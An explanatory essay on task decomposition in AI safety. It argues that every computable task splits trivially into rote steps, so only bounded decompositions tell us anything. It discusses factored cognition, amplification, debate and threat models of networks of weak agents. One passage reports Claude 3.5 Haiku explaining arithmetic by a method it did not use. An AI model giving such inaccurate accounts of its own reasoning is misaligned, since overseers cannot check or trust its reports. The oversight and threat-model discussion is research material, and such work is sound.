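# Why every task decomposes trivially, and what the existence of a decomposition proves

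## What does it mean for a task to decompose, and who relies on it?

Task decomposition means dividing a piece of work into smaller subtasks whose combined results accomplish the whole. Programmers decompose a program into functions, and schoolchildren decompose a long multiplication into entries from the times table. The idea is important in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Some researchers hope to supervise very capable AI by dividing its work into steps small enough for people to check. Others expect that many narrow AI systems could together do whatever one general system could do. If so, perhaps nobody needs to build the general system, or perhaps systems that look harmless individually could be dangerous in combination.

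Each of these arguments assumes that some task "decomposes", or that it doesn't. Without further limits on what that means, every task a computer can do decomposes, because a computer only carries out very simple steps. A few definitions are needed to make the assumption informative.

### One multiplication, split two ways

A *task* specifies which outputs are acceptable for each input, whatever system produces them. Multiplying 987 by 123 is a task with one acceptable output, 121,401. A child, a calculator and a language model all perform the same task if they produce that number.

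A *decomposition* is a set of subtasks, with rules for passing results between them, that together perform the task. Long multiplication is an example. Suppose nine workers each multiply one digit of 987 by one digit of 123, and five more workers each take a column. A column worker adds the products in that column to the carry from the column to its right, writes down the last digit of the sum and passes the rest to the left. The units worker receives only 7 × 3 = 21, so writes 1 and carries 2. The tens worker adds 24, 14 and 2 to get 40, writes 0 and carries 4. The hundreds worker adds 27, 16, 7 and 4 to get 54, writes 4 and carries 5. The thousands worker adds 18, 8 and 5 to get 31, writes 1 and carries 3. The last worker adds 9 and 3 and writes 12, which completes the answer, 121,401.

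Each of these fourteen subtasks is a *piece*, which is a subtask that one worker does and nobody splits further. The worker may be a person, a model or a logic gate. The *size* of the decomposition is its number of pieces, here 14. Its *depth* is the number of pieces in the longest chain where each piece needs the result of the one before. The nine multipliers can work at the same time, but the columns must be added in order because of the carries. The longest chain is one product followed by five columns, so the depth is 6.

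*Piece capability* is the highest level of ability that any single piece requires, which here means knowing the times table and being able to add four small numbers. The *interface* is the information that one piece must receive from or pass to another. The worker on the hundreds column receives four small numbers, passes on a 5, and never sees 987 or 123. The *decomposer* is whoever or whatever chooses the split and the rules for assembling the results. Here the decomposers are the inventors of long multiplication, not any of the fourteen workers. A child who could do every piece might never have thought of the method.

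The same task also splits by rows, with one worker each to compute 987 × 3, 987 × 20 and 987 × 100, and a fourth to add the results.

| | Digit by digit | Row by row |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 14 | 4 |
| Depth | 6 | 2 |
| Piece capability | times table; sums of up to four small numbers | a three-digit number times one digit; a sum of three long numbers |
| Interface | numbers below 100 | the whole of 987 going in, results up to 98,700 coming out |

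These quantities describe a way of splitting the multiplication, not the multiplication itself. In this case, using weaker workers requires ten extra pieces and a longer chain.

### Splitting the task and splitting the thinking

The fact that simple steps suffice for a task doesn't show that every system which does the task thinks in simple, meaningful steps, though people easily infer this. For example, someone quick with numbers may work out 987 × 123 as 123,000 minus 13 × 123, without ever computing 7 × 3. A machine with a big enough table of stored products would look the answer up without doing any arithmetic. The fourteen-piece decomposition exists in both cases, but it doesn't describe how either system gets the answer.

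*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) follows the computation inside Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku as it adds 36 and 59. The model used two parallel paths, one to estimate the rough size of the sum and the other to work out its last digit exactly. Asked how it had reached 95, it described the school method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from texts written by people, but learned to do arithmetic separately, without such hints. The tracing method captures only a fraction of a model's computation, so there is surely more to it than these two paths, but they are enough to show that the model did not add the numbers the way it described.

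A system could match the school method of addition on nearly every test while using a different method, so correct answers alone don't show which method it uses. Of the ten billion ways to pair two five-digit numbers, only 0.002% produce a carry that runs through every digit, as in 55555 + 44445, according to *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024).

A network can also fail to learn a decomposition that exists for its task. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres et al., 2025) compares two small networks trained on products of four-digit numbers. One was shown written-out intermediate steps early in training. The researchers then removed the steps a few at a time, and the network reached 100% accuracy. Its first layer computes and stores products of pairs of digits, and its second layer retrieves the ones it needs for each digit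 of the answer. The other network, trained only on questions and answers, stayed below 1% accuracy. It never learned the middle digits and showed no sign of the running sums that the successful network tracked. Because it couldn't multiply, it isn't evidence about systems that succeed by other means, for which Haiku's addition is better evidence. Even the successful network represents the ten digits as the corners of a pentagonal prism, which isn't part of the school method.

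Bai and colleagues attribute the failure to long-range dependency, meaning that a digit of the product can depend on digits far away in the input. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, disputes that this is a fact about multiplication. Wei laid out the digit products on a two-dimensional grid, so that every step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells, and trained a network with 321 adjustable numbers on binary inputs of two to six digits. The network then multiplied 4,096-digit binary numbers without an error in a sample of 50 pairs. A transformer, the design behind most language models, learned the single step perfectly from the same grid but failed when it had to repeat the step many times. Wei concludes that the pattern of dependencies depends on the representation and architecture as well as the task, which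 is consistent with the table above. Distant digits are still connected in Wei's grid, but through a long chain of local steps, with 4,106 steps needed for the 4,096-digit products.

### Oversight by many small workers

*Factored cognition* is the name that Ought, a research non-profit, uses for hard thinking done through many small and mostly independent tasks whose workers do not see the whole. Ought's *Factored Cognition* illustrates the idea with a thought experiment. A person with a computer and 15 minutes can answer many questions, but not one about an unfamiliar branch of physics, because learning the terms alone would take too long. The person is then allowed to delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves, who are equally able and also limited to 15 minutes, but so fast that their answers come back at once. Each copy gets 100 assistants of its own, and so on down. This approach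 is attractive for safety because people can inspect the reasoning. The tutorial version of Ought's *Factored Cognition* contrasts systems built on steps that people can understand and supervise with systems that developers optimise from end to end, checking only the final result.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano took the recursion to its limit in *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018), which describes a man named Hugh who can consult a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he too could consult the machine. Hugh therefore consults a copy of himself, who consults another copy, without end. HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH". A commenter noted that each Hugh has to hand down easier questions, because nothing gets solved if he merely passes on his own. Another asked what a finite version could do with ten levels, ten questions per person and one day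 for each person. Christiano tentatively guessed that this tree of more than a billion person-days could get from no calculus to general relativity, at least if its members could also pass along references to one another's work. The questioner doubted it, since one day isn't enough to become fluent in calculus.

Nobody can run HCH, but a model can train towards it. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) have a human expert answer a question with the help of several copies of the current model. In the first step, *amplification*, the expert poses subquestions, the copies answer them, and the expert combines the answers. In the second, *distillation*, the model trains to predict the whole team's answer directly. The improved model then supplies the copies for another round. In their experiments, the researchers replaced the human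 with a hand-written program and used five puzzles. One was to find where an item ends up after a fixed shuffle of 64 items is repeated *k* times, which the program splits into two runs of half as many shuffles. The models learned almost as fast as models that trained on the correct answers. Christiano and colleagues say these results don't show whether people can decompose real-world tasks. They think people probably can, because human organisations often outperform individuals and because the team only has to do somewhat better than a single copy for training to make progress.

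Amplification requires a way to decompose the task, but the trained model need not think in those steps. Amplification's inventors expect the finished model to work differently from the tree of subquestions. They see this as a strength, because solving the parts of an interesting problem separately can be much less efficient than considering it whole. The drawback is that approving every step in the tree doesn't show a person any of the steps the finished model takes.

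In *debate*, two opposing AI systems choose the steps. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game in which each system states an answer, the two take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. Suppose one system claims that 987 × 123 is 121,501, and the other replies that the hundreds digit is wrong. The first must then either insist that 27, 16, 7 and 4 (the products and carry in the hundreds column) add up to a number ending in 5, or misstate one of those four numbers, in which case the other system asks where it came from. The judge only has to check one small sum or product, even if they could never multiply 987 by 123. The full argument for an answer may be an enormous tree of points and counterpoints, but the judge sees only one path through it. In a first experiment, Irving and colleagues used as judge a weak image classifier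 that saw six pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when debating systems chose the pixels. Debate depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues call whether this is true an empirical question. As with amplification, the method doesn't restrict how the debaters themselves think.

### Many services, or one undivided system

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, K. Eric Drexler (2019) relies on decomposition to obtain advanced capability. He objects to picturing very advanced AI as a single mind pursuing its own goals. Experience with software suggests to him that specialised services can be combined to provide complex ones, with some services only coordinating others. Developing a new service is itself a service, which can be split into interpreting requests, suggesting implementations, testing and monitoring. Such a collection could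 in time cover every task that people want done, and he thinks a self-improving general agent would then add little of value. Each service is *bounded* in its purpose rather than its ability, unlike a fifteen-minute worker in Ought's tree, whose ability is limited. A translation service might draw on superhuman knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology but would still only translate. Drexler acknowledges that the same services could help people build dangerous agents or strengthen those with bad intentions.

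Decomposition also matters to *threat models*, accounts of how AI could cause a catastrophe. Some centre on one highly capable system that plans and acts on its own over a long period. These accounts may apply only if the dangerous capability needs an undivided system, because developers who could get the same results from lesser systems might never build the more capable one. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) observe that most current safety methods assume a single artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do any task that people routinely do. They describe another route to general intelligence, a "patchwork" of agents that each fall short of AGI. In their small-scale example, one agent gathers news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third runs the analysis, and a coordinator writes a financial report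 that none of them could have produced alone. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) extends the idea to networks of AGI agents, such as fully automated corporations, whose superintelligence would be a property of the collective. *Position* (2026) argues for pursuing general intelligence through agents that divide tasks among themselves, instead of scaling up one model.

Drexler and Tomašev et al. start from much the same premise but draw different lessons. Drexler argues that if the capability decomposes, nobody has to build a single, undivided agent. Tomašev et al. worry that a network could become generally capable without anyone recognising it at once, because no single system in it would pass a test for general intelligence. Both may be right, but neither conclusion follows from the existence of a decomposition alone. A network of weak agents is dangerous only if something in it can find the decomposition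 and the network has the resources to carry it out. Drexler's services have to meet the same conditions before they can replace anything.

### A hypothesis without limits

The general claim behind the oversight schemes is the *factored cognition hypothesis*. Stated informally, it is that people can perform any task by splitting it into smaller and smaller subtasks until a human can do each of the smallest ones. This version doesn't limit the number of subtasks. In Ought's thought experiment, three levels of assistants already require 1,010,101 people, whose quarter-hours add up to about 29 years, and the hypothesis could still be true if some task needed thirty levels. It also doesn't limit how long the chain may be or specify who has to find the split.

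A *trivial decomposition* is therefore enough to satisfy the hypothesis for any computable task. This kind of decomposition exists for every computable task, so we learn nothing about a particular task from the fact that it has one. An overseer with a budget and a deadline needs a *bounded decomposition*, one that meets stated limits on size, depth, piece capability, interface and decomposer. So does anyone who hopes to replace a general agent with services, or who fears that a network of weak agents will become a general agent, though they may need different limits.

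## Why does every task have a trivial decomposition?

A language model runs on chips that multiply, add and compare numbers. A person with a pencil can do the same, only much more slowly. This is most of the proof that a trivial decomposition always exists. The rest is checking that the model does nothing else and that the same is true of other programs.

### A neural network on paper

A neural network consists of *units*. Each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers called *weights*, adds up the products and another fixed number called the *bias*, and applies a simple function to the total. The simplest of these functions, and perhaps the most common, leaves a positive total unchanged and turns any other total into 0 (*Simple Neural Networks and Neural Language Models*, Stanford University lecture slides).

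One example is *exclusive-or*, a function of two inputs, each 0 or 1. It equals 1 if exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. An exercise from the University of Waterloo computes it using a network with two inputs, two "hidden" units in the middle and one output unit. Various weights work. In one set, hidden units A and B both have weights 1 and 1, but A has a bias of 0 and B has a bias of −1. The output unit multiplies A's result by 1 and B's by −2, and has a bias of 0.

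Suppose a clerk receives these numbers and the inputs 1 and 1. For unit A, the clerk multiplies 1 by 1 twice, adds the products to get 2, adds the bias of 0, and keeps the 2 because it is positive. For unit B, the products again add up to 2, and the clerk adds the bias of −1 and keeps the resulting 1. For the output unit, the clerk multiplies 2 by 1 and 1 by −2, then adds the products to get 0, the correct answer when both inputs are 1. The same steps give the correct answers for the other three pairs of inputs.

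| Inputs | Unit A | Unit B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | −1, which becomes 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

If every multiplication, addition and comparison with zero goes to a different worker, this decomposition has a size of 15 and a depth of 8.

The clerk doesn't need to have heard of exclusive-or. Changing the −2 to −1 makes the network compute ordinary "or" instead, which equals 1 when at least one input is 1. The work still takes fifteen steps and is no harder, and a worker who does only one of them can't tell which function the network computes.

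### From fifteen steps to two hundred billion

A language model is much bigger than this, but its operations are almost as simple. *microgpt*, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, is a complete language model in 200 lines of code, including the code that trains it. The program computes every number by adding, multiplying, raising to a power, taking a logarithm or an exponential, or replacing negative numbers with 0. Karpathy writes that everything the file leaves out "is just efficiency." The model trains on 32,000 first names and then generates new ones, such as "kamon" and "karai". It has 4,192 adjustable numbers, while modern commercial models have hundreds of billions.

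A clerk could run this model by hand. To produce each letter, the clerk would multiply by about 3,500 weights and add each product to a total, which makes roughly 7,000 steps, or 19 hours at ten seconds a step. The name "kamon" has five letters and an end marker, so it would take about five days of nonstop work. The clerk would also need printed tables for the exponentials and powers, and dice to pick each letter at random according to the model's probabilities. Training uses the same few operations, so the clerk could also train the model, given far more time.

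For a commercial model, Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (2025) estimates about two operations for every weight in use, one multiplication and one addition, to produce a single *token*, which is about three-quarters of a word. Its figure for OpenAI's GPT-4o, deliberately on the high side, is 100 billion weights in use at a time. Each token then takes

2 × 100 billion = 200 billion operations.

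At ten seconds per step, one clerk would need two trillion seconds, or about 63,000 years, to produce one token. A million clerks who divided the work perfectly would need about 23 days. If everyone on Earth joined in, each person would do about 25 steps, and they would finish the token in about four minutes. Nobody could divide the work perfectly, though, since many steps have to wait for the results of others. For an answer of 500 tokens, roughly a page, the million clerks would need about 32 years even with perfect division.

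Training a recent leading model takes around 10²⁶ operations, each of which a person could do on a calculator, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). If every person on Earth did one operation a second, they would finish in about 400 million years.

These times make the clerks impractical, but they don't affect the proof. Each clerk receives two numbers and an instruction and passes on one number. If the clerks round their results as the chip does and use the same random choices, they will produce the same text as the chip. If the model can answer a question about organic chemistry in Finnish, so can a building full of clerks who know no chemistry and no Finnish. No one has to understand how the model works, because the clerks only carry out its arithmetic.

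### One rule is enough

Multiplying long decimals is still a skill, but it isn't necessary either. A chip stores every number as a row of 0s and 1s, called *bits*, and does arithmetic with *logic gates*, tiny circuits that each turn one or two bits into a single bit. One kind, the NAND gate, is enough for all of this arithmetic. It gives 0 if both inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise. A worker who can follow that rule can replace the gate.

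Four such workers can compute exclusive-or. The first applies the rule to both inputs. The second applies it to the left input and the first worker's result, and the third applies it to the right input and the first worker's result. The fourth applies it to the results of the second and third. With inputs 1 and 0, the first worker gets 1, the second gets 0, the third gets 1 and the fourth gets 1, the correct answer. This decomposition has a size of 4 and a depth of 3, so it is both smaller and simpler than the neural network.

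The same works for any function with a fixed number of bits going in and one bit coming out. Write out a table with a row for every possible input. For each row where the answer should be 1, build a small circuit that recognises exactly that row, using "and" and "not". Then join all these circuits with "or", so that the final answer is 1 if any of them has recognised its row. Now replace each "not", "and" and "or" with NAND gates:

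- "not *x*" is NAND applied to *x* and *x*;
- "*x* and *y*" is "not" applied to the NAND of *x* and *y*;
- "*x* or *y*" is NAND applied to "not *x*" and "not *y*".

If a function has several bits of output, each bit gets its own circuit. This construction always works, but it is very wasteful for large inputs because the table of inputs and outputs doubles in length with every extra input bit. In 1913, Henry Sheffer published a proof that a single logical operation can express all the others. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024) traces neural networks to a 1943 model of the brain cell as a computing element that propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not", could describe.

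A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, but a program may have to handle inputs of any length. Alan Turing dealt with that case in 1936 by thinking about clerks. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* explains, a "computer" was then a person who calculated for a living, as many thousands did in business, government and research. They used *effective methods*, which are finite lists of exact instructions that give the result in a finite number of steps, need only paper and pencil, and require no insight or ingenuity.

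Turing assumed that a clerk of this kind can distinguish only finitely many symbols, sees only a limited part of the page at once, changes one square of the paper at a time, and has only finitely many states of mind that matter to the calculation. Given these assumptions, a very simple machine, called a *Turing machine*, can do the clerk's work. It has a strip of paper divided into squares and a finite table of rules. At each step it reads one square, looks up the rule for that symbol and its current state, writes a symbol, moves by at most one square, and changes state.

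Suppose the strip holds a row of 0s and 1s and the task is to say whether the number of 1s is odd. With two squares, this is exclusive-or again. Each square has a worker, and the first worker starts with the word "even". A worker who sees a 0 passes on the same word, and a worker who sees a 1 passes on the opposite word. The word the last worker passes on is the answer, and the method works for a strip of any length. Most Turing machines have longer tables and move back and forth, but their steps are no harder.

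The *Church-Turing thesis* holds that Turing machines can carry out every effective method. Logicians accept it on very strong evidence, though it has no formal proof because "effective method" is an informal idea. The trivial decomposition relies instead on the converse, that a person can follow any Turing machine's program by rote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this is easy to establish because the program is itself a list of exact instructions. Since a Turing machine can run anything that an ordinary computer can, the converse covers every program on every computer.

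### Trying every answer

Clerks who copy a program need one that already solves the problem. If the answers can be checked, the clerks don't need such a program, because they can list every possible answer and check each one.

Suppose the task is to find a whole number, other than 1 and 8,051, that divides 8,051 exactly. If there is one, the smallest must be below 90, because 90 × 90 is more than 8,051. So 88 workers each take a different number from 2 to 89 and try the division. The worker with 83 finds that it goes into 8,051 exactly 97 times. Nobody needed number theory, and the workers didn't have to talk to one another.

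The same method finds mathematical proofs. A formal proof is a finite string of symbols, and a clerk can check by rote whether each line follows from earlier ones. To prove a theorem, clerks can therefore write out every string in order of length and check each one. If the theorem has a proof, they will eventually reach it, even if no mathematician would ever have thought of it. There are usually too many candidates for this to be practical, and the method doesn't work when nobody can say what a good answer looks like. For example, a clerk can't check by rote whether "invest in railways" is a good answer. But if a simple check exists and some answer passes it, enumeration reduces the problem to a series of simple checks, even when nobody knows how to solve it.

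### Leaving it all to one worker

Any task that one worker can do has a trivial decomposition, in which that worker does the whole task and everyone else sits idle. This meets the definition of a decomposition, with a single piece. In an online argument about whether people divide problems up well, one participant observed that a group of 100 can do in a month anything that one person can do in a month, by having one member do it alone. The participant added that real groups sometimes fail at this because it doesn't occur to them. On this view, what matters for factored cognition is whether the group can succeed when every member has only a small, simple task.

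The trick makes evidence from organisations hard to interpret. Someone else in the same argument pointed out that nearly all start-ups that sell for more than $100 million have over 100 employees, and took this as a sign that dividing up the work helps. That may well be right, but the same figures would appear if a handful of people had built the valuable part and the company had then hired the rest with the proceeds. The first participant recalled that Instagram had 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion. Headcount alone can't settle which explanation is correct, because that depends on what the hardest single job in the company was and who did it.

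Similarly, a system of AI agents may have several parts, but if one agent is a very capable model and the others fetch its files, the system's success is not evidence that weak parts are enough.

Any task a computer can do can be decomposed in two opposite ways. It can be split among an enormous number of NAND workers that each need almost no ability, or given whole to a single worker that needs all the ability the task requires.

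### The general result

These constructions support the following proposition.

*Suppose that some program, given any input that a task allows, always finishes with an acceptable output. Then for each of those inputs there is a finite decomposition in which every worker applies one fixed rule to two bits, passes on one bit, and need not know what the task is.*

A program that finishes uses a finite number of steps and a finite amount of memory, so one can lay out its whole run as a finite circuit, with a layer of gates for each step, and build that circuit from NAND gates. If a worker takes the place of each gate, the workers together produce the program's output, which is acceptable by assumption.

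The proposition assumes unlimited time and an unlimited supply of workers who make no mistakes. It also assumes that the input or the program contains all the information the answer depends on. Somebody has to supply the program, which for a language model includes its billions of weights, and the proof doesn't show how to find them. The proposition covers only the part of a task that consists of computation. If the task is to build a bridge, it covers calculating where each beam should go but not lifting the beams into place.

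Under these assumptions, the kind of task makes no difference, so the result cannot help distinguish dangerous tasks from safe ones. If there are no limits on the decomposition, the probability that a capability decomposes is 1 for any capability a computer could have, whether dangerous or harmless. Evidence should change the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of its probabilities under them, which here is 1 to 1. Learning that a capability decomposes should therefore not change a person's estimate of the danger.

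A model that only multiplies and adds can still be dangerous, because a model that plans cyberattacks also does only that, just as the same clerk can work out both "or" and exclusive-or. Nor does the fact that a dangerous capability decomposes show that a crowd of weak, harmless models could reproduce it in practice. By the same reasoning, a crowd of clerks could reproduce it, but nobody worries about the clerks because even a million of them would need about 23 days to produce one token. The claim that a task "does not decompose" is false of anything a computer can do, unless the speaker has some limit in mind. The speaker usually does, and the disagreement is about that limit.

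### A useful level in between

Supporters of decomposition know that a trivial one always exists. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) proposes splitting long tasks into the smallest possible steps and giving each step to a separate call to a language model, an approach the researchers tested on a puzzle with over a million moves. In discussing its limits, they note that a decomposition already exists in the primitive operations that processors execute. They hope there is another, between those operations and the whole problem, that still uses language and keeps different contexts and behaviours apart. For them, the central open question is whether there are important problems for which nobody can find such a decomposition.

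Both of Meyerson and colleagues' conditions exclude the trivial decomposition. One requires the pieces to use language, so that a person can read them and a language model can attempt them. In long multiplication, for example, anyone who has been to school can understand "add up the tens column", but nobody can interpret the output of the nine-hundredth NAND gate. The other condition keeps contexts apart, which limits what each worker sees. Meyerson and colleagues also say how able a worker has to be. A step is small enough if the model is likely to answer it correctly and no wrong answer is more likely.

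They also expect safety benefits. They argue that if each model has a narrow and clearly defined job, people can restrict what it sees and audit what it does. This argument depends heavily on dividing the task into pieces of intermediate size. A NAND worker's job couldn't be narrower or more clearly defined, yet an inspector could audit every worker, find no fault, and still have no idea what the circuit was for. To be easy to oversee, the pieces must also be large enough to mean something to the inspector.

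### Tasks outside the result

Some tasks have no program. Turing-machine programs are finite texts, so a numbered list could contain them all. Georg Cantor proved in 1874 that no such list can contain every real number, so some real numbers have digits that no program can produce, and Turing gave specific examples. Turing also showed that no program can decide, for every formula of first-order logic (the logic of "all" and "some"), whether the formula is provable. Alonzo Church had independently proved this a few months earlier.

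A crowd of clerks writing out every string would meet this obstacle partway through. They would eventually find a proof if the formula had one, but otherwise they would go on forever, and in general they could never safely stop and answer "no".

This exception gives a powerful AI no advantage over a crowd of weak workers, because an AI that runs on a computer is itself a program and can't perform a task that no program can perform. The exception also applies only to finding one method that works for all formulas. For any single formula the answer is either "yes" or "no", and a worker who happens to write down the right word has performed the task.

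Facts that have left no trace are a similar case. In an online discussion of debate, one participant defended the claim that every question with a correct answer has a tree of subquestions, possibly an enormous one, whose steps a person could verify. Another asked what Plato had for lunch two days before he met Socrates. Suppose it was fish, and that no argument from anything we know could establish this. A worker who writes "fish" answers correctly, so the task has a one-piece decomposition, but no tree of any size could give a person a reason to believe the answer.

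The first participant agreed that debate would never arrive at "fish", but had used "a correct answer" to mean the answer people would want from an AI if they knew everything it knew. Here, that would be that nobody can tell, or perhaps a guess based on what ancient Greeks usually ate. The claim survives the example on that reading, but it no longer covers every truth. The participant also thought the claim was presumably false if the tree has a fixed depth limit, and set aside questions that an AI could answer but not justify to people. Clerks who worked through such an AI's arithmetic would write down the same answers and be just as unable to justify them.

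## How does counting the pieces change the claim?

A crowd of clerks can do anything a computer can if there is no limit on the number of clerks. Setting a limit is the simplest way to turn "this task decomposes" into a claim that could be false.

### What exhaustive search costs

Exhaustive search works on any task with checkable answers, and its cost is easy to calculate. If an answer consists of *n* unknown bits, there are 2ⁿ candidates, because each extra bit doubles the number. Suppose a group of workers can make 10¹⁸ checks a second between them. They get through every 60-bit answer in about a second and every 80-bit answer in two weeks. For 100 bits they need up to

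2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.3 × 10³⁰ checks,

which takes about 40,000 years. Hiring a thousand times as many workers would bring only ten more bits within reach.

Exhaustive search gives an upper limit on the number of pieces a task needs, and the smallest decomposition may have far fewer. Finding a divisor of 8,051 by trying every candidate took 88 workers, and doing the same for a 60-digit number could take 10³⁰. But an ordinary laptop can factor a 60-digit number within a minute, because mathematicians have found methods that don't try every divisor.

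In *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science* (1988), the philosopher Christopher Cherniak applied this kind of arithmetic to theories that treat people as perfectly consistent in their beliefs. Suppose someone's beliefs are built from *n* basic statements with "and", "or" and "not". A truth table with 2ⁿ lines lists every way of making the statements true or false, and the beliefs are consistent if they all come out true on at least one line. Cherniak imagined a computer that checks one line in the time light takes to cross a proton and runs for 20 billion years, his figure for the age of the universe. It would check fewer than 2 × 10⁴¹ lines, but the table for 138 statements has more than 3 × 10⁴¹. With today's estimate of 13.8 billion years, it couldn't finish the table for 137.

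Cherniak roughly estimated that a person has 2.3 million words, concepts, facts, memories and goals in total. He complained that researchers test a model of the mind on tiny examples and then assume it will work for a whole mind. But his figure for checking consistency assumes the use of truth tables, which are not the best available method. Modern programs can often check large sets of statements quickly because they rule out whole groups of truth-table lines at once, although some sets are still too hard for them.

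### Most functions need enormous circuits

For most functions, no better method exists. Claude Shannon proved this in 1949 by counting. A function that takes *n* bits and returns one bit has a table with 2ⁿ rows. Each row can hold a 0 or a 1, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) such functions. For 10 bits, that is more than 10³⁰⁸.

Now count the circuits with *s* NAND gates. Each gate has two inputs, and each input comes either from one of the *n* original bits or from one of the *s* gates. There are therefore at most (*n* + *s*)² ways to connect one gate, and at most (*n* + *s*)²ˢ ways to connect all of them. Each circuit computes only one function, so circuits of this size can cover every function only if

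(*n* + *s*)²ˢ ≥ 2^(2ⁿ).

Taking logarithms shows that *s* must be at least roughly 2ⁿ/(2*n*). A more careful count gives about 2ⁿ/*n*, and every function has a circuit of about that size. For 100 bits, even the rough count shows that nearly all functions need more than 6 × 10²⁷ gates, which is only about 200 times fewer than the number of rows in the full table.

A limit on size therefore makes the claim informative. Every function of 100 bits decomposes into NAND gates, but almost none decomposes into fewer than 10²⁰ of them, so learning that a particular function does tells us something about that function.

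But Shannon's argument doesn't identify any of the difficult functions. Nearly all of them are patternless tables that nobody would want to compute. The tasks that matter in arguments about AI are unusual because a brain or a neural network of known size often performs them already. In those cases, a decomposition about as large as that system must exist, but we don't know how much smaller another one could be, or how much simpler its parts could be.

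### A mind in a lookup table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that converses sensibly without doing anything most people would call thinking. Its programmers have written down every sensible conversation of up to, say, an hour. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and replies with the next line. Block wanted to show that intelligent behaviour isn't enough for intelligence. His machine also decomposes conversation into very simple pieces, since each worker could store one conversation and compare it with what the person has typed.

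The difficulty is the number of workers. With 26 letters and a space, there are more possible messages of 56 characters than there are atoms in the observable universe, about 10⁸⁰. Most of those messages are gibberish, but suppose each new letter of sensible English only doubles the number of possible messages, which is close to a later estimate of Shannon's. The table would still need more entries than there are atoms once messages reached about 270 characters.

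The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed Block's machine in a 2011 essay on why philosophers should care about computational complexity. A table exists in principle for conversations of any fixed length, so a sceptic can reasonably claim only that no program of a reasonable size could hold such a conversation. Aaronson's criterion for "reasonable" comes from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, and is based on how these resources grow as the input gets longer. Growth is *polynomial* if the resources required stay below some fixed power of the input's length, such as *n*² or *n*³. It is *exponential* if they multiply by a constant factor each time the input lengthens by a fixed amount, as 2ⁿ does.

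Long multiplication takes nine single-digit products for two three-digit numbers and 100 for two ten-digit numbers. A lookup table needs a million rows for three-digit numbers and 10²⁰ for ten-digit numbers. By Aaronson's criterion, we learn something about multiplication from long multiplication but not from the table, because any function has a table.

Another advantage of the criterion is that it hardly depends on what counts as a piece. Replacing each worker who knows the times table with a few hundred NAND gates makes the decomposition a few hundred times larger whatever the length of the numbers, so polynomial growth stays polynomial. The exact size of a decomposition, however, depends heavily on the choice of pieces.

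### Growth rates and fixed budgets

Growth rates describe what happens as inputs get longer without limit, whereas safety arguments usually concern one input size and a fixed budget. Someone overseeing an AI system may need to know whether 10,000 calls to a small model can check a particular program by Friday. A growth rate alone doesn't answer that question, because the program has only one length.

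The growth rate can even mislead. A method that takes *n*¹⁰ steps is polynomial, but when *n* is 1,000 it needs 10³⁰ steps, nearly as many as the 100-bit search. A method that takes 2^(*n*/100) steps is exponential, but for the same *n* it needs only 1,024. The polynomial method doesn't become the faster one until *n* passes about 13,750. Algorithms like these are uncommon in practice, so growth is usually a good first guide. But some of the most important results of autumn 2026 concern growth and make no difference at any practical size.

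One of them is about a function called the *permanent*. For a square grid of four numbers, with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a 13 × 13 grid, each is a sum of more than six billion products, as NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* explains. A standard shortcut finds that determinant in about 1,400 arithmetic steps. In 1979 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut.

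Anthropic and OpenAI both published proofs of Valiant's conjecture on 23 November 2026. As Aaronson (2026) describes the result in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, any circuit that computes the permanent of an *n* × *n* grid by adding and multiplying must grow faster than every polynomial in *n*. This proves that a particular task does not decompose, given a stated limit on size and a stated kind of worker. Anthropic's minimum circuit size is 2 to the power of some constant times (log *n*)^(4/3), far below the roughly 2ⁿ steps that the best known method takes. Aaronson's statement of the minimum leaves the constant open, so it doesn't give a minimum number of workers for a 13 × 13 grid.

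### The fall of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

A month earlier, the same two companies had removed a limit on size that many researchers relied on. The limit concerned *3-SAT*, the problem of deciding whether a collection of short conditions can all hold at once. The problem has *n* statements, each true or false, and each condition joins up to three of them with "or", as in "A is true, or B is false, or D is true". 3-SAT is Cherniak's consistency problem for very short beliefs.

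Exhaustive search tries 2ⁿ combinations, but computer scientists had long known faster methods, which need roughly 1.307ⁿ steps. For 100 statements that comes to about 4 × 10¹¹ steps, so the workers who needed 40,000 years for exhaustive search would finish in less than a microsecond. The number of steps still grows exponentially, and with 259 statements these methods need about as many steps as exhaustive search needs with 100.

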